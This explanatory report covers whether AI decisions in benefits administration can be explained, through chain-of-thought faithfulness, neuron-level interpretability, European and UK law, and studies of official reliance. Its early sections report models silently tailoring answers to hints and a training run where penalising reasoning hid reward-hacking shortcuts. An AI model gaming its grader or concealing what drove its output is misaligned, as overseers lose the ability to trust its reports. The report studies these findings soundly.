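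### Influences from inside the file

In most hint experiments, the hint is part of the user's message. An office's language model would more often find the caseworker's note among documents it retrieves from a case system. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location matters. They wrote scenarios on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included material that revealed the user's leanings. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. In some versions, a summary stated the user's preference outright. In others, the model had to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

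A chain of thought counted as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference; mentioning the preference was not enough. Among answers that followed the preference, chains of thought were open less often on all 15 models when the material came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). They were also open less often on every model when the preference had to be inferred from raw documents. Another language model judged the chains of thought. A second judge model gave higher estimates of openness for every model but reproduced the main pattern.

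Telling the models to name their sources did not reliably solve the problem. When Gema and colleagues instructed them to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, the difference in silent tailoring between the two routes narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message.

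The experiment concerned the user's preferences, so it does not directly measure the effect of a remark about a claimant. But a case file is mostly raw documents that reach the model through a tool, and openness was lowest for that combination on every model. An office that relied on results from hints typed into a chat window would probably overestimate how much the reasoning discloses.

### What training does to the written reasoning

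The chain of thought is an output, so training can shape it. Dhoot and colleagues followed the OLMo-3 family of models through four published stages of training. The model followed simple hints most often, and most openly, after the stage in which it learned to imitate example answers. In its chain of thought, it often reached the right answer, noted that the hinted answer conflicted with it, and described giving way to the hint. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to argue its way to the hinted answer and present that answer as its own conclusion. An officer would find this later reasoning more convincing but would learn less from it.

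Google reported a more direct case in October 2026. Developers often train models with automatic grading, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

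This was a small run, separate from any model that Google released. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably removed the mentions in the first run. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A public authority could make the same mistake with good intentions by asking its supplier for a model whose reasoning never mentions a claimant's nationality. If the supplier trained the model by penalising such mentions, the model might stop mentioning nationality but still respond to it, and the authority would have lost one of the few ways of noticing.

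### Reading the network itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid the problem by studying the network's internal values instead of the text it writes. Each unit, or neuron, produces a number as the network processes a text. Researchers can collect the passages that make a neuron respond most strongly, guess what it detects, and then change its value to see whether the output changes. In the benefits case, they might find a neuron that responds to descriptions of dishonesty and is strongly active at the word "evasive". If lowering its value removed the doubts from the summary, that would be evidence that the note had influenced the summary, whatever reason the model had given.

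Two publications from late 2026 suggest that individual neurons are a better starting point for explaining a model than many researchers thought. Those researchers had doubts because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of those in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative values count separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

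If these findings hold more widely, they make it much easier to label the parts of a network. An officer would still need to know how the network used those parts in a particular case. The two small scoring models f and g had the same two labelled inputs, yet correcting the claimant's income would have cleared her under f but not under g. A language model combines a very large number of such parts for every word of the summary.

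To explain one decision, a researcher would have to find the neurons that mattered for that file, test them by intervention, including in combination, and condense the results into something an officer could read. Somebody would have to decide what to leave out. Finding that a "dishonesty" neuron influenced the summary would still identify only a cause, not a justification. It might give the officer reason to disregard the summary, but it would not show whether the claimant is entitled to the money.

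Relins and Birks, writing before the two neuron publications appeared, consider the interpretability of language models an experimental research programme and not yet a means of assurance. They point out that the methods need a great deal of computing power and produce results that are hard to act on. Clearer neurons help with labelling, but neither publication shows how to turn a labelled network into a readable account of one decision.

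### An illusion of explainability

Relins and Birks argue that police forces lose ways to explain results when they replace purpose-built tools with general-purpose AI. A purpose-built tool has defined inputs and one type of output, so an analyst can at least ask which inputs influenced a result. A general-purpose model accepts and returns any text, so the same analysis does not work on it. Yet it appears easier to explain because it can produce a fluent justification for everything it writes, which Relins and Birks call a "compelling illusion of explainability". Someone reviewing a risk summary cannot tell whether the accompanying reasons reflect how the model produced it or are just a plausible justification.

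They are somewhat generous to the older tools. SHAP gives f and g identical explanations, so a defined set of inputs does not guarantee a useful account of how a model combines them. They also agree with Barez and colleagues (2025) that nobody should treat a model's stated reasoning as evidence of interpretability. The hint experiments support the view that stated reasoning is more informative when it mentions an influence than when it omits one. An officer who reads that the caseworker's note made the claimant seem unreliable has good reason to look at the note and discount the summary, but learns very little if the reasoning does not mention the note.

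Their point about access is harder to answer. An authority that uses a commercial model through an interface sends text to the supplier's computers and gets text back, without seeing the internal values that interpretability research requires. Relins and Birks see little reason to expect suppliers to give access to those values. The authority could instead run a model whose parameters are public, such as those tested by Young and by Gema and colleagues, but it would still need specialists to interpret the internal values.

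Relins and Birks also doubt that human review can make up for the missing explanation. They argue that a reviewer can find a mistake in a summary only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out again, which takes up the time the model was supposed to save. This argument is overstated for individual claims, since an officer can check the March earnings in a few minutes. But it is convincing for omissions, because a summary that leaves out the letter about two bankrupt employers contains no false sentence to check, and only someone who reads the whole file will notice. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces prefer purpose-built tools where these can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence of how the models behave in specific police tasks.

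An authority without access to the internals can still record what the model did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) explains the behaviour of AI agents using the log of their actions. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps. The paper's program splits the agent's task into requirements and records, for each one, whether the agent treated it as settled and which log entry, if any, supports that. It separates evidence returned by a tool from the agent's own statements. If the agent wrote that the March earnings did not match without opening the employer's return, the explanation would show that this finding rested only on the agent's own statement. Human and automated evaluators judged these explanations more faithful to the log than those a language model wrote when simply asked to explain the log.

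A log records which documents the agent opened, but not how much each one influenced the summary. If the agent opened both the return and the caseworker's note, the office would have to run the file again without the note, as in the hint experiments, to see what difference the note made. It would need several runs with the note and several without, since the same model can word a summary differently each time. If the doubts about entitlement mostly disappeared when the note was removed, the officer would know more than she could have learned from the model's own explanation, though only about the one influence tested.

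## What explanation does the law require from a public authority?

A benefits office that suspends a payment normally has to tell the claimant why, whether an officer reached the conclusion alone or a model suggested it. This legal duty of a public authority to state the grounds for its decision, called the duty to give reasons, is much older than machine learning. Newer European rules on automated decisions add a right to learn how a system used the person's data, and an office can meet one of these obligations without meeting the other.

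### The duty to give reasons

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976 requires authorities to state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision. French authorities must give the legal and factual considerations behind most unfavourable decisions. In Denmark the reasons must cover the whole decision, relate to the particular case and be truthful, but authorities may use standard phrases. Under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration includes a duty on EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes impose one, and courts do so where fairness requires it. The House of Lords held in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) that reasons may be brief, as long as a reader can see why the authority decided as it did on the main disputed points.

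A letter stating that the claimant's declared earnings for March differ from those her employer reported lets her respond, for instance with a payslip, and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. It also lets a court check whether the regulation allows suspension on that ground. A letter that mentions only "doubts about entitlement" does not allow any of this. Writing down the specific reason, rather than such a general one, also makes the officer compare the figures and lets a manager see whether colleagues treat similar mismatches alike.

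The duty to give reasons has exceptions. A German authority may omit them when it issues similar decisions in large numbers or with automatic equipment, if the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. This exception might cover a notice of a routine pension increase, but it is unlikely to cover the suspension of someone's income.

### The same standard for officials and machines

Some European administrative lawyers conclude that black-box models require no new kind of explanation. Their example is a Danish municipality that refuses to compensate a parent for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The statute covers serious, chronic or long-term illness. To explain its refusal adequately, the municipality must name the child's illness, state what counts as serious and say why this illness is not serious enough. It is not expected to provide a scan of the caseworker's brain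 or a history of her education, because neither would connect the refusal to the statute. The lawyers argue that a model's weights are irrelevant for the same reason. In their view, an authority that used a machine to help with a decision should give the same reasons it would owe if an official had worked alone, and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

This argument usefully stops an authority from sending a technical printout, such as a list of SHAP values, instead of reasons.

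The comparison with the brain is weaker. Courts do not ask about an official's neurons, but they do ask what the official took into account, which is a level of description between neurons and the final letter. In English judicial review, a court can overturn a decision that relied on something irrelevant, even if the letter is faultless. The Danish rule that reasons must be truthful also makes this level relevant, since a letter can cite a correct fact that played no part in the decision. A court can examine a human official's notes and emails, and sometimes hear the official as a witness, but nobody can describe a black-box model at this middle level.

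As the lawyers could reply, officials also hide their motives or do not know them, and the law has long tolerated this. But a prejudiced model affects every file in the office, while a prejudiced caseworker affects only her own.

### The administrative Turing test

To keep machine-assisted decisions up to the human standard, the same lawyers propose an "administrative Turing test". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In the administrative version, an official and an AI system each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, without knowing who wrote which, chooses the draft that decides the case and explains the decision more convincingly, then finalises and signs it. The final decision then becomes part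 of the system's training data. A variant that requires less work randomly assigns each case to either the system or an official for drafting.

The proposal deals well with the risk that a system that learns only from decisions it drafted itself would repeat old practice indefinitely, for instance by never recognising a newly described illness as serious. Drafts that officials write from scratch bring new practice into the data. The double draft also helps when the two outcomes differ, because the senior official then has to find out why.

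Comparing the system's draft with an official's is less convincing as a test of explanation. The senior official compares only the texts, and current language models write fluent official letters, so a system could easily pass without its letters reflecting what produced its conclusions. Drafting every decision twice also takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. The test suits only written decisions in fields with many similar precedents, which is where its proponents would use it. It can't be applied to a risk score of 0.7, because a score provides no draft to compare with an official's.

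### When the score is the only ground

A decision can have sound legal grounds even when the score cannot be explained, depending on how the officer uses the score. If the 0.7 only leads the officer to the mismatch in the March figures, the mismatch is the ground for the suspension, and the letter would be just as sound if the file had been picked at random. The model's selection of files may still be discriminatory, but showing this requires evidence about many files, which no single letter would contain.

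If the official finds nothing and suspends the payment anyway, the only truthful reason she can give is the score. She could write that the regulation allows suspension where there is real doubt about entitlement, and that about seven in ten files with this score contain an error. These reasons have the right form, because they link a fact to a rule and an outcome, but they fail at their main purpose because the claimant cannot answer them. The claimant has no way to dispute that her file scored 0.7, and nobody can tell her which entry to correct or whether a letter about two bankrupt employers would remove the doubt.

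A legislature could avoid the difficulty by making the score itself the legal test, much as the US disability grid does with its table of yes-or-no answers. An authority could then give a complete legal ground by stating the score. But anyone can read the grid and argue that a line in it is unreasonable, whereas a legislature that adopted a black-box score would not know the content of the rule it had enacted.

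Letters drafted by language models are a harder case. If the officer compares the March figures herself and concludes that the mismatch justifies suspension, it becomes her reason, whatever led the model to mention it. But if she signs without checking the figures, the letter gives a reason that no person relied on.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) concerns the processing of personal data, not the quality of the legal grounds. It applies to public authorities as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually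 need the last exception. People subject to solely automated decisions of this kind can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

Much depends on the word "solely". *Case C-634/21* (2023), known as *SCHUFA*, came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) because a lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but claimed trade secrecy for the factors and their weights. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

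The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. Where a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, whether or not the person affected invokes the prohibition. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to give an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not have the information.

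The benefits officer is in much the same position as the lender's staff when she receives a number from a system she cannot explain. If officers suspended almost every payment with a score above 0.7, a claimant could argue that the score was the decision, even though an officer signed the letter. The analogy is imperfect because *SCHUFA* involved two organisations, whereas the benefits office both calculates the score and acts on it, so the information is not split between two organisations. An office that can show its officers often disagree with the score is in a much stronger legal position.

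### What counts as meaningful information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what the person can demand. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert thought the company should also disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check this information.

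The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The data controller must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

| Information or argument | The Court's position |
|---|---|
| A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm | Not enough by itself |
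| A detailed description of every step | Not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible |
| How far different personal data would have led to a different result | A national court could find this sufficient for profiling |
| "The system is too complex to explain" | No excuse |
| "The information is a trade secret" | The company must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests case by case |

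The judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), words this slightly more strongly, adding "and how they have been used". Even under the judgment's wording, listing only the inputs would be risky, because the Court also required an explanation of the procedure.

The passage about different data describes a counterfactual explanation without using the term. An example would be telling the claimant whether a regular income would have kept her file below the threshold.

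The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. This rules out an account that is merely plausible, such as an explanation a language model generates after writing a summary. But the CJEU gave the customer no direct way to check faithfulness. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU replied that she can check whether her personal data are correct, and that the company must explain why its two results differed. It did not endorse the expert's list. A claimant who distrusts an explanation therefore depends on a court or a regulator to investigate it. Regulators can demand whatever they need for an investigation.

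### The AI Act

Article 22 does not cover claimants when an officer has genuinely considered the decisions about them, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to cover many of these claimants. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The benefits office's model is very probably one of these systems.

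Under Article 14, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that the officers overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. The article does not prescribe an explanation of each output. A developer could argue that error rates and good instructions are enough, but an officer who has to interpret a particular score of 0.7 correctly would have reason to want more.

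Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when an authority bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The decision does not have to be solely automated. An office could satisfy the article fairly easily by writing that a model had flagged the file and that an officer had then found a mismatch in the March earnings. If the flag was the only ground, the score would be the main element of the decision, and the text does not make clear how far the office must explain what produced the score.

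Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right. Radtke's *Right to explanation* points out that, since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, which raises the question of how the two rights interact. Article 86 may add little to the GDPR for fully automated decisions. It will probably matter most where a model recommends a decision and an officer signs it.

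The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including the design duties in Article 14. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade body Leaseurope says the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is separate from these requirements, in the remedies section of Chapter IX, so the new date does not by itself determine when claimants can first rely on it.

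### Matching explanation methods to the law

Several groups of lawyers and computer scientists have tried to establish which explanation methods would satisfy these rules. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024). They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them, especially faithfulness and estimates of confidence in an explanation.

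Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, went further and ranked ten methods. They read Article 86 as calling for explanations of a single decision, after the fact, that are faithful, robust and short. Faithful here means that the explanation lists the features that influenced the output and no others. Robust means mainly that similar files get similar explanations, with a smaller weight on resistance to manipulation. A complete account of the model's rationale is not required for Article 86, in their reading. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property, divided by 5 and averaged the three categories. For the methods discussed earlier, their ratings and formula give these results:

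| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ratings are relative judgments based on the literature. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the three researchers revised all of them. They varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the ranking did not change. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the judgment lies in the ratings, which they did not vary in this check.

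SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is defined. In the two-model example, SHAP correctly identifies both features as the only ones that mattered, so it deserves full marks by this definition. But it cannot show the claimant whether correcting her income would have cleared her. Counterfactuals can, and they match what the CJEU said a national court could accept, yet DiCE ranks below SHAP. It loses most of its points on stability, because repeated runs can return different counterfactuals. An office might reasonably consider that a smaller problem than giving the claimant shares of a score that she cannot use. If the aim is contestation, meaning a challenge to get the decision corrected or overturned, DiCE should probably rank above SHAP.

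*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) derives mathematical guarantees for explanations instead of ranking methods. It does this for two sample "explanation cards", one for counterfactuals in loan decisions and one for SHAP in medical diagnosis, and argues that such cards could help meet the AI Act's obligations. This fits the finding of Günther and colleagues that an explanation is often uninformative unless the recipient also knows how simple or stable the model is. But a guarantee about the explanation would not supply the legal ground that the duty to give reasons requires.

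### Rulings that treat opacity as a bar

If no method produces an adequate explanation, the authority may have to do without the model. The CJEU came close to saying so in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), which concerned an EU directive under which governments screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Any criteria that authorities compare the data with must be determined in advance. The Court held that this requirement excludes machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI can make it impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

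The first of these two reasons follows from the directive's words "pre-determined criteria" and concerns systems that keep changing in use. The benefits office's network stopped learning before the office installed it, so its rules, however obscure, are fixed. The second reason, opacity, also applies to a fixed network, since its scores are no easier to understand. But the Court gave that reason in a case about mass screening of travellers, and has not turned it into a general ban on black-box models in administration.

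In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld a law allowing authorities to make individual administrative decisions by algorithm alone, because the law included safeguards. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm. If the person asks for an administrative review, the authority cannot decide that review by algorithm alone. An authority also may not rely solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal protected secrets.

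The Conseil also required authorities to keep enough control of an algorithm and its changes to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval must not be the sole basis of an individual decision. Neither that prohibition nor the first reason in *Ligue des droits humains* would apply to the benefits office's frozen network. The office would have much more trouble giving a detailed and intelligible explanation, since neither a detailed parameter list nor a readable SHAP chart clearly meets both requirements.

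The French prohibition covers only decisions that rest exclusively on the algorithm. An authority can therefore avoid it by having an officer sign the decision, so the prohibition's effect depends on how much the officer must contribute.

### The United Kingdom's gap

British law similarly distinguishes solely automated decisions from those with meaningful human involvement. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has applied since 5 February 2026 to significant decisions based on personal data and solely on automated processing. The authority must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a person intervene. None of these duties applies once there is meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. In judging whether involvement is meaningful, an authority must consider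 how far it reached the decision by profiling, so a signature alone should not be enough. An officer who reads the file and then follows the score when in doubt probably takes the decision outside Article 22C.

Huq argues that an older common-law rule fills this gap. In *Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council had decided to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate and he doubted that the council could select pupils in time without them. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so the order was unlawful.

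The duty would require the benefits office to inquire into the model as well as the claimant's file. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability, and must do so more thoroughly the more it relies on the output. If the office bought its model without asking how often it errs on self-employed claimants, and then suspended a self-employed claimant's payment based on a score, it would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

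This duty leaves authorities considerable discretion. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority mainly decides what to look into. An authority breaches the duty only if the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because information about a system becomes central when an authority relies heavily on that system.

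An English precedent gives some support to a duty to investigate the software. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its statutory equality duty by failing to satisfy itself that its facial recognition system was free of racial and sex bias. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force. However, the ruling rests on equality legislation, not on *Tameside*.

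Even if courts accept the argument in full, it would not give the claimant an explanation. The office could meet the duty with test results and error rates and still be unable to say what produced her score of 0.7. The duty also concerns what the authority knew, not what it told her. It would protect her against reliance on an untested model, but it would still allow the authority to use a black box that had been tested.

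### Reasons on the record in Canada

Canadian courts focus on the written reasons. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an authority required to give reasons must justify its decision through those reasons, and that a court may not uphold a badly reasoned decision by supplying better ones. This is stricter than the English practice that worries Jennifer Cobbe, which allows public bodies to offer justifications written after the decision. A Canadian benefits office that had written only "doubts about entitlement" could not normally defend the decision in court by pointing to the March earnings.

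The Federal Court applied this approach to software in *Haghshenas* (2023). A man who had been refused a work permit argued that the refusal rested on Chinook, a tool immigration officers use to process files. The court found that an officer had made the decision, although it accepted that AI had assembled some of the input. It then asked whether the refusal was reasonable given the officer's reasons and the record, and upheld it. In the judge's view, the use of AI did not change that test.

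This is close to what the European lawyers who proposed the administrative Turing test recommend, and it has the same weakness. *Vavilov* stops an authority from inventing reasons after the claimant has sued, but not from signing reasons that a machine wrote before the decision letter was sent. Unless the record shows what the system contributed and what the officer checked, a court that considers only the reasons and the record cannot tell the officer's own reasons from the machine's.

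## Do explanations help officials make better decisions?

Many of these legal rules depend on the officer contributing her own judgment. An accurate and readable explanation of why a benefits file scored 0.7 improves decisions only if officers who see it accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones more often than officers who see only the score.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers define appropriate reliance as following a machine's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An overall accuracy figure can hide how often people do each.

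Suppose the office tests its officers on 100 past files, and the model's advice is right on 70 of them. With the score alone, officers follow right advice 80% of the time and overrule wrong advice 40% of the time, so they decide 56 + 12 = 68 files correctly. Adding an explanation makes them more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. They now follow right advice 90% of the time and overrule wrong advice 30% of the time, so they decide 63 + 9 = 72 files correctly. Their accuracy rises, but they also accept 21 of the 30 wrong recommendations, up from 18.

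Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement therefore came from cases where the AI was right, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

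Trust differs from reliance in being an attitude rather than a behaviour. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with various kinds of information about an AI system. Their answers included 60 different actions, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. One doctor struggled to name any and settled on "I think I would trust the application more." A benefits officer might discover that the model is wrong by phoning the employer, but not by merely feeling better about its output of 0.7.

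Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether explanations improve decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers who checked facts with an AI system's help found its explanations helpful, particularly when its advice was correct or highly confident. A claimant most needs the officer to notice when the system is confident but wrong, and a high average helpfulness rating is weak evidence that the officer will.

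### The most an explanation could add

If an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may be bad, or there may have been nothing left for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to distinguish the two. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each kind of file turns out each way and always picks the action with the best expected result. How well she does with all the information in the file sets a ceiling for any human:

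R(X) = average over files x of [ max over actions a of E[ u(a, s) | x ] ]

Here s is the truth about the case, u(a, s) is the value of taking action a when s is true, and E[… | x] is the expected value given the file. The baseline, R(∅), is her result without looking at any file. The difference R(X) − R(∅) is the most anyone could gain from using the information well.

Suppose half of the flagged files at the benefits office contain an error, and each correct decision on whether to suspend earns one point. Without opening a file, the ideal decision-maker is right half the time, so R(∅) = 0.5. Suppose also that half of the files include a letter from a former employer, and that 20% of files with a letter contain an error, compared with 80% of those without. If she checks for the letter, she is right 80% of the time, so R(X) = 0.8. An officer who has this information cannot average more than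 0.8, whatever explanation she is given.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the file and the score. The program computes the explanation from the score and the model's inputs, so the explanation can't contain any information about the case beyond what is in them. It is useful only to people who don't make full use of the information they already have. A chart with "number of employers" at the top gives the officer no new fact about the claimant, but it may prompt her to look for the letter.

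The next step is to measure how often officers are right without the explanation. If they are right on 70% of files, the explanation can add at most 10 percentage points. (Guo and colleagues calculate this by giving the officers' decisions to the ideal decision-maker, who in this example would adopt them.) If officers reach 73% with the explanation, it has produced three-tenths of the possible gain. If they were already right on 79% without it, a disappointing result would be very weak evidence about the explanation's value.

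Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were favourable, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the method, the results differed because participants were bad at spotting fake reviews and so had much room to improve, whereas the explanations of product reviews contained almost no information that people's own judgments did not already capture.

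In the first experiment, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points, and its uncertainty range (3 to 10 points) overlaps with that of real highlighting (7 to 13). Random highlighting gives no information about what the model relied on. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or take the program more seriously. An office that only compared explanation with no explanation would have credited LIME with the whole improvement.

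The ceiling may be far above anything a person could reach, because the ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the model is for every kind of file and the officer doesn't. The test also requires a correct answer to compare the decision with. A full check can establish whether a payment was wrong, but there is often no comparable way to establish whether a child's illness is "serious". Finally, the test measures only an explanation's effect on the quality of the decision, so an explanation that failed might still give the claimant something to contest.

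### More confidence, little more accuracy

The older evidence was already discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. In the 2021 experiment on product reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept advice that came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate.

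Most of the experiments in that literature predate the fluent explanations that language models write. So far, this fluency seems to affect people's feelings and how often they agree with the AI more than their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants made predictions from census and student records with an AI system's help. Those who also got a neutrally worded explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but no type of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. The most persuasive wording worked less well, perhaps because participants could tell that it was meant to sway them.

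*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of seeing an AI's answer from the effect of seeing its explanation. Participants got 37.0% of hard questions right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation, but their accuracy did not. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so if it kept up that record, they would have done far better by copying every answer. The explanations corrected neither too little reliance on the AI nor too much.

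The likely reason, according to earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking whether it is accurate or coherent. For an officer, this is worse than getting a useless explanation, because if she is more certain of a wrong suspension, she is presumably less likely to reopen it when the claimant writes in.

### Tests on public decisions

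Crowdworkers answering quiz questions are a long way from a benefits office. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, came closer with realistic Dutch asylum and residence-permit cases. Participants read the applicable law and decided 30 cases, either alone or with a suggestion from one of two systems. A system of written rules showed which rules had led to its suggestion. A machine-learning system gave only a suggestion and a level of certainty. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so anyone who followed them all would have got 15 cases right. The average numbers of correct decisions were:

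| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

People who could see the rules made about a fifth fewer mistakes than people with the machine-learning system. This is some of the best evidence for intelligible systems in government, but it supports interpretable models, not explanations of black boxes. The two systems also reached their suggestions by different methods and could go wrong in different ways, so visibility was not the only difference between them. The statistical test compared all three conditions at once, which leaves the gap between the two systems less certain than the gap between help and no help.

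Experience made a difference of more than three cases in 30, compared with just over one for visible rules. Janssen and colleagues defined experience loosely, though. They could not recruit enough officials at the Dutch immigration service, so most participants were master's students, and international students counted as experienced because they had once applied for a visa. Even experienced participants who could see the rules missed some of the wrong suggestions.

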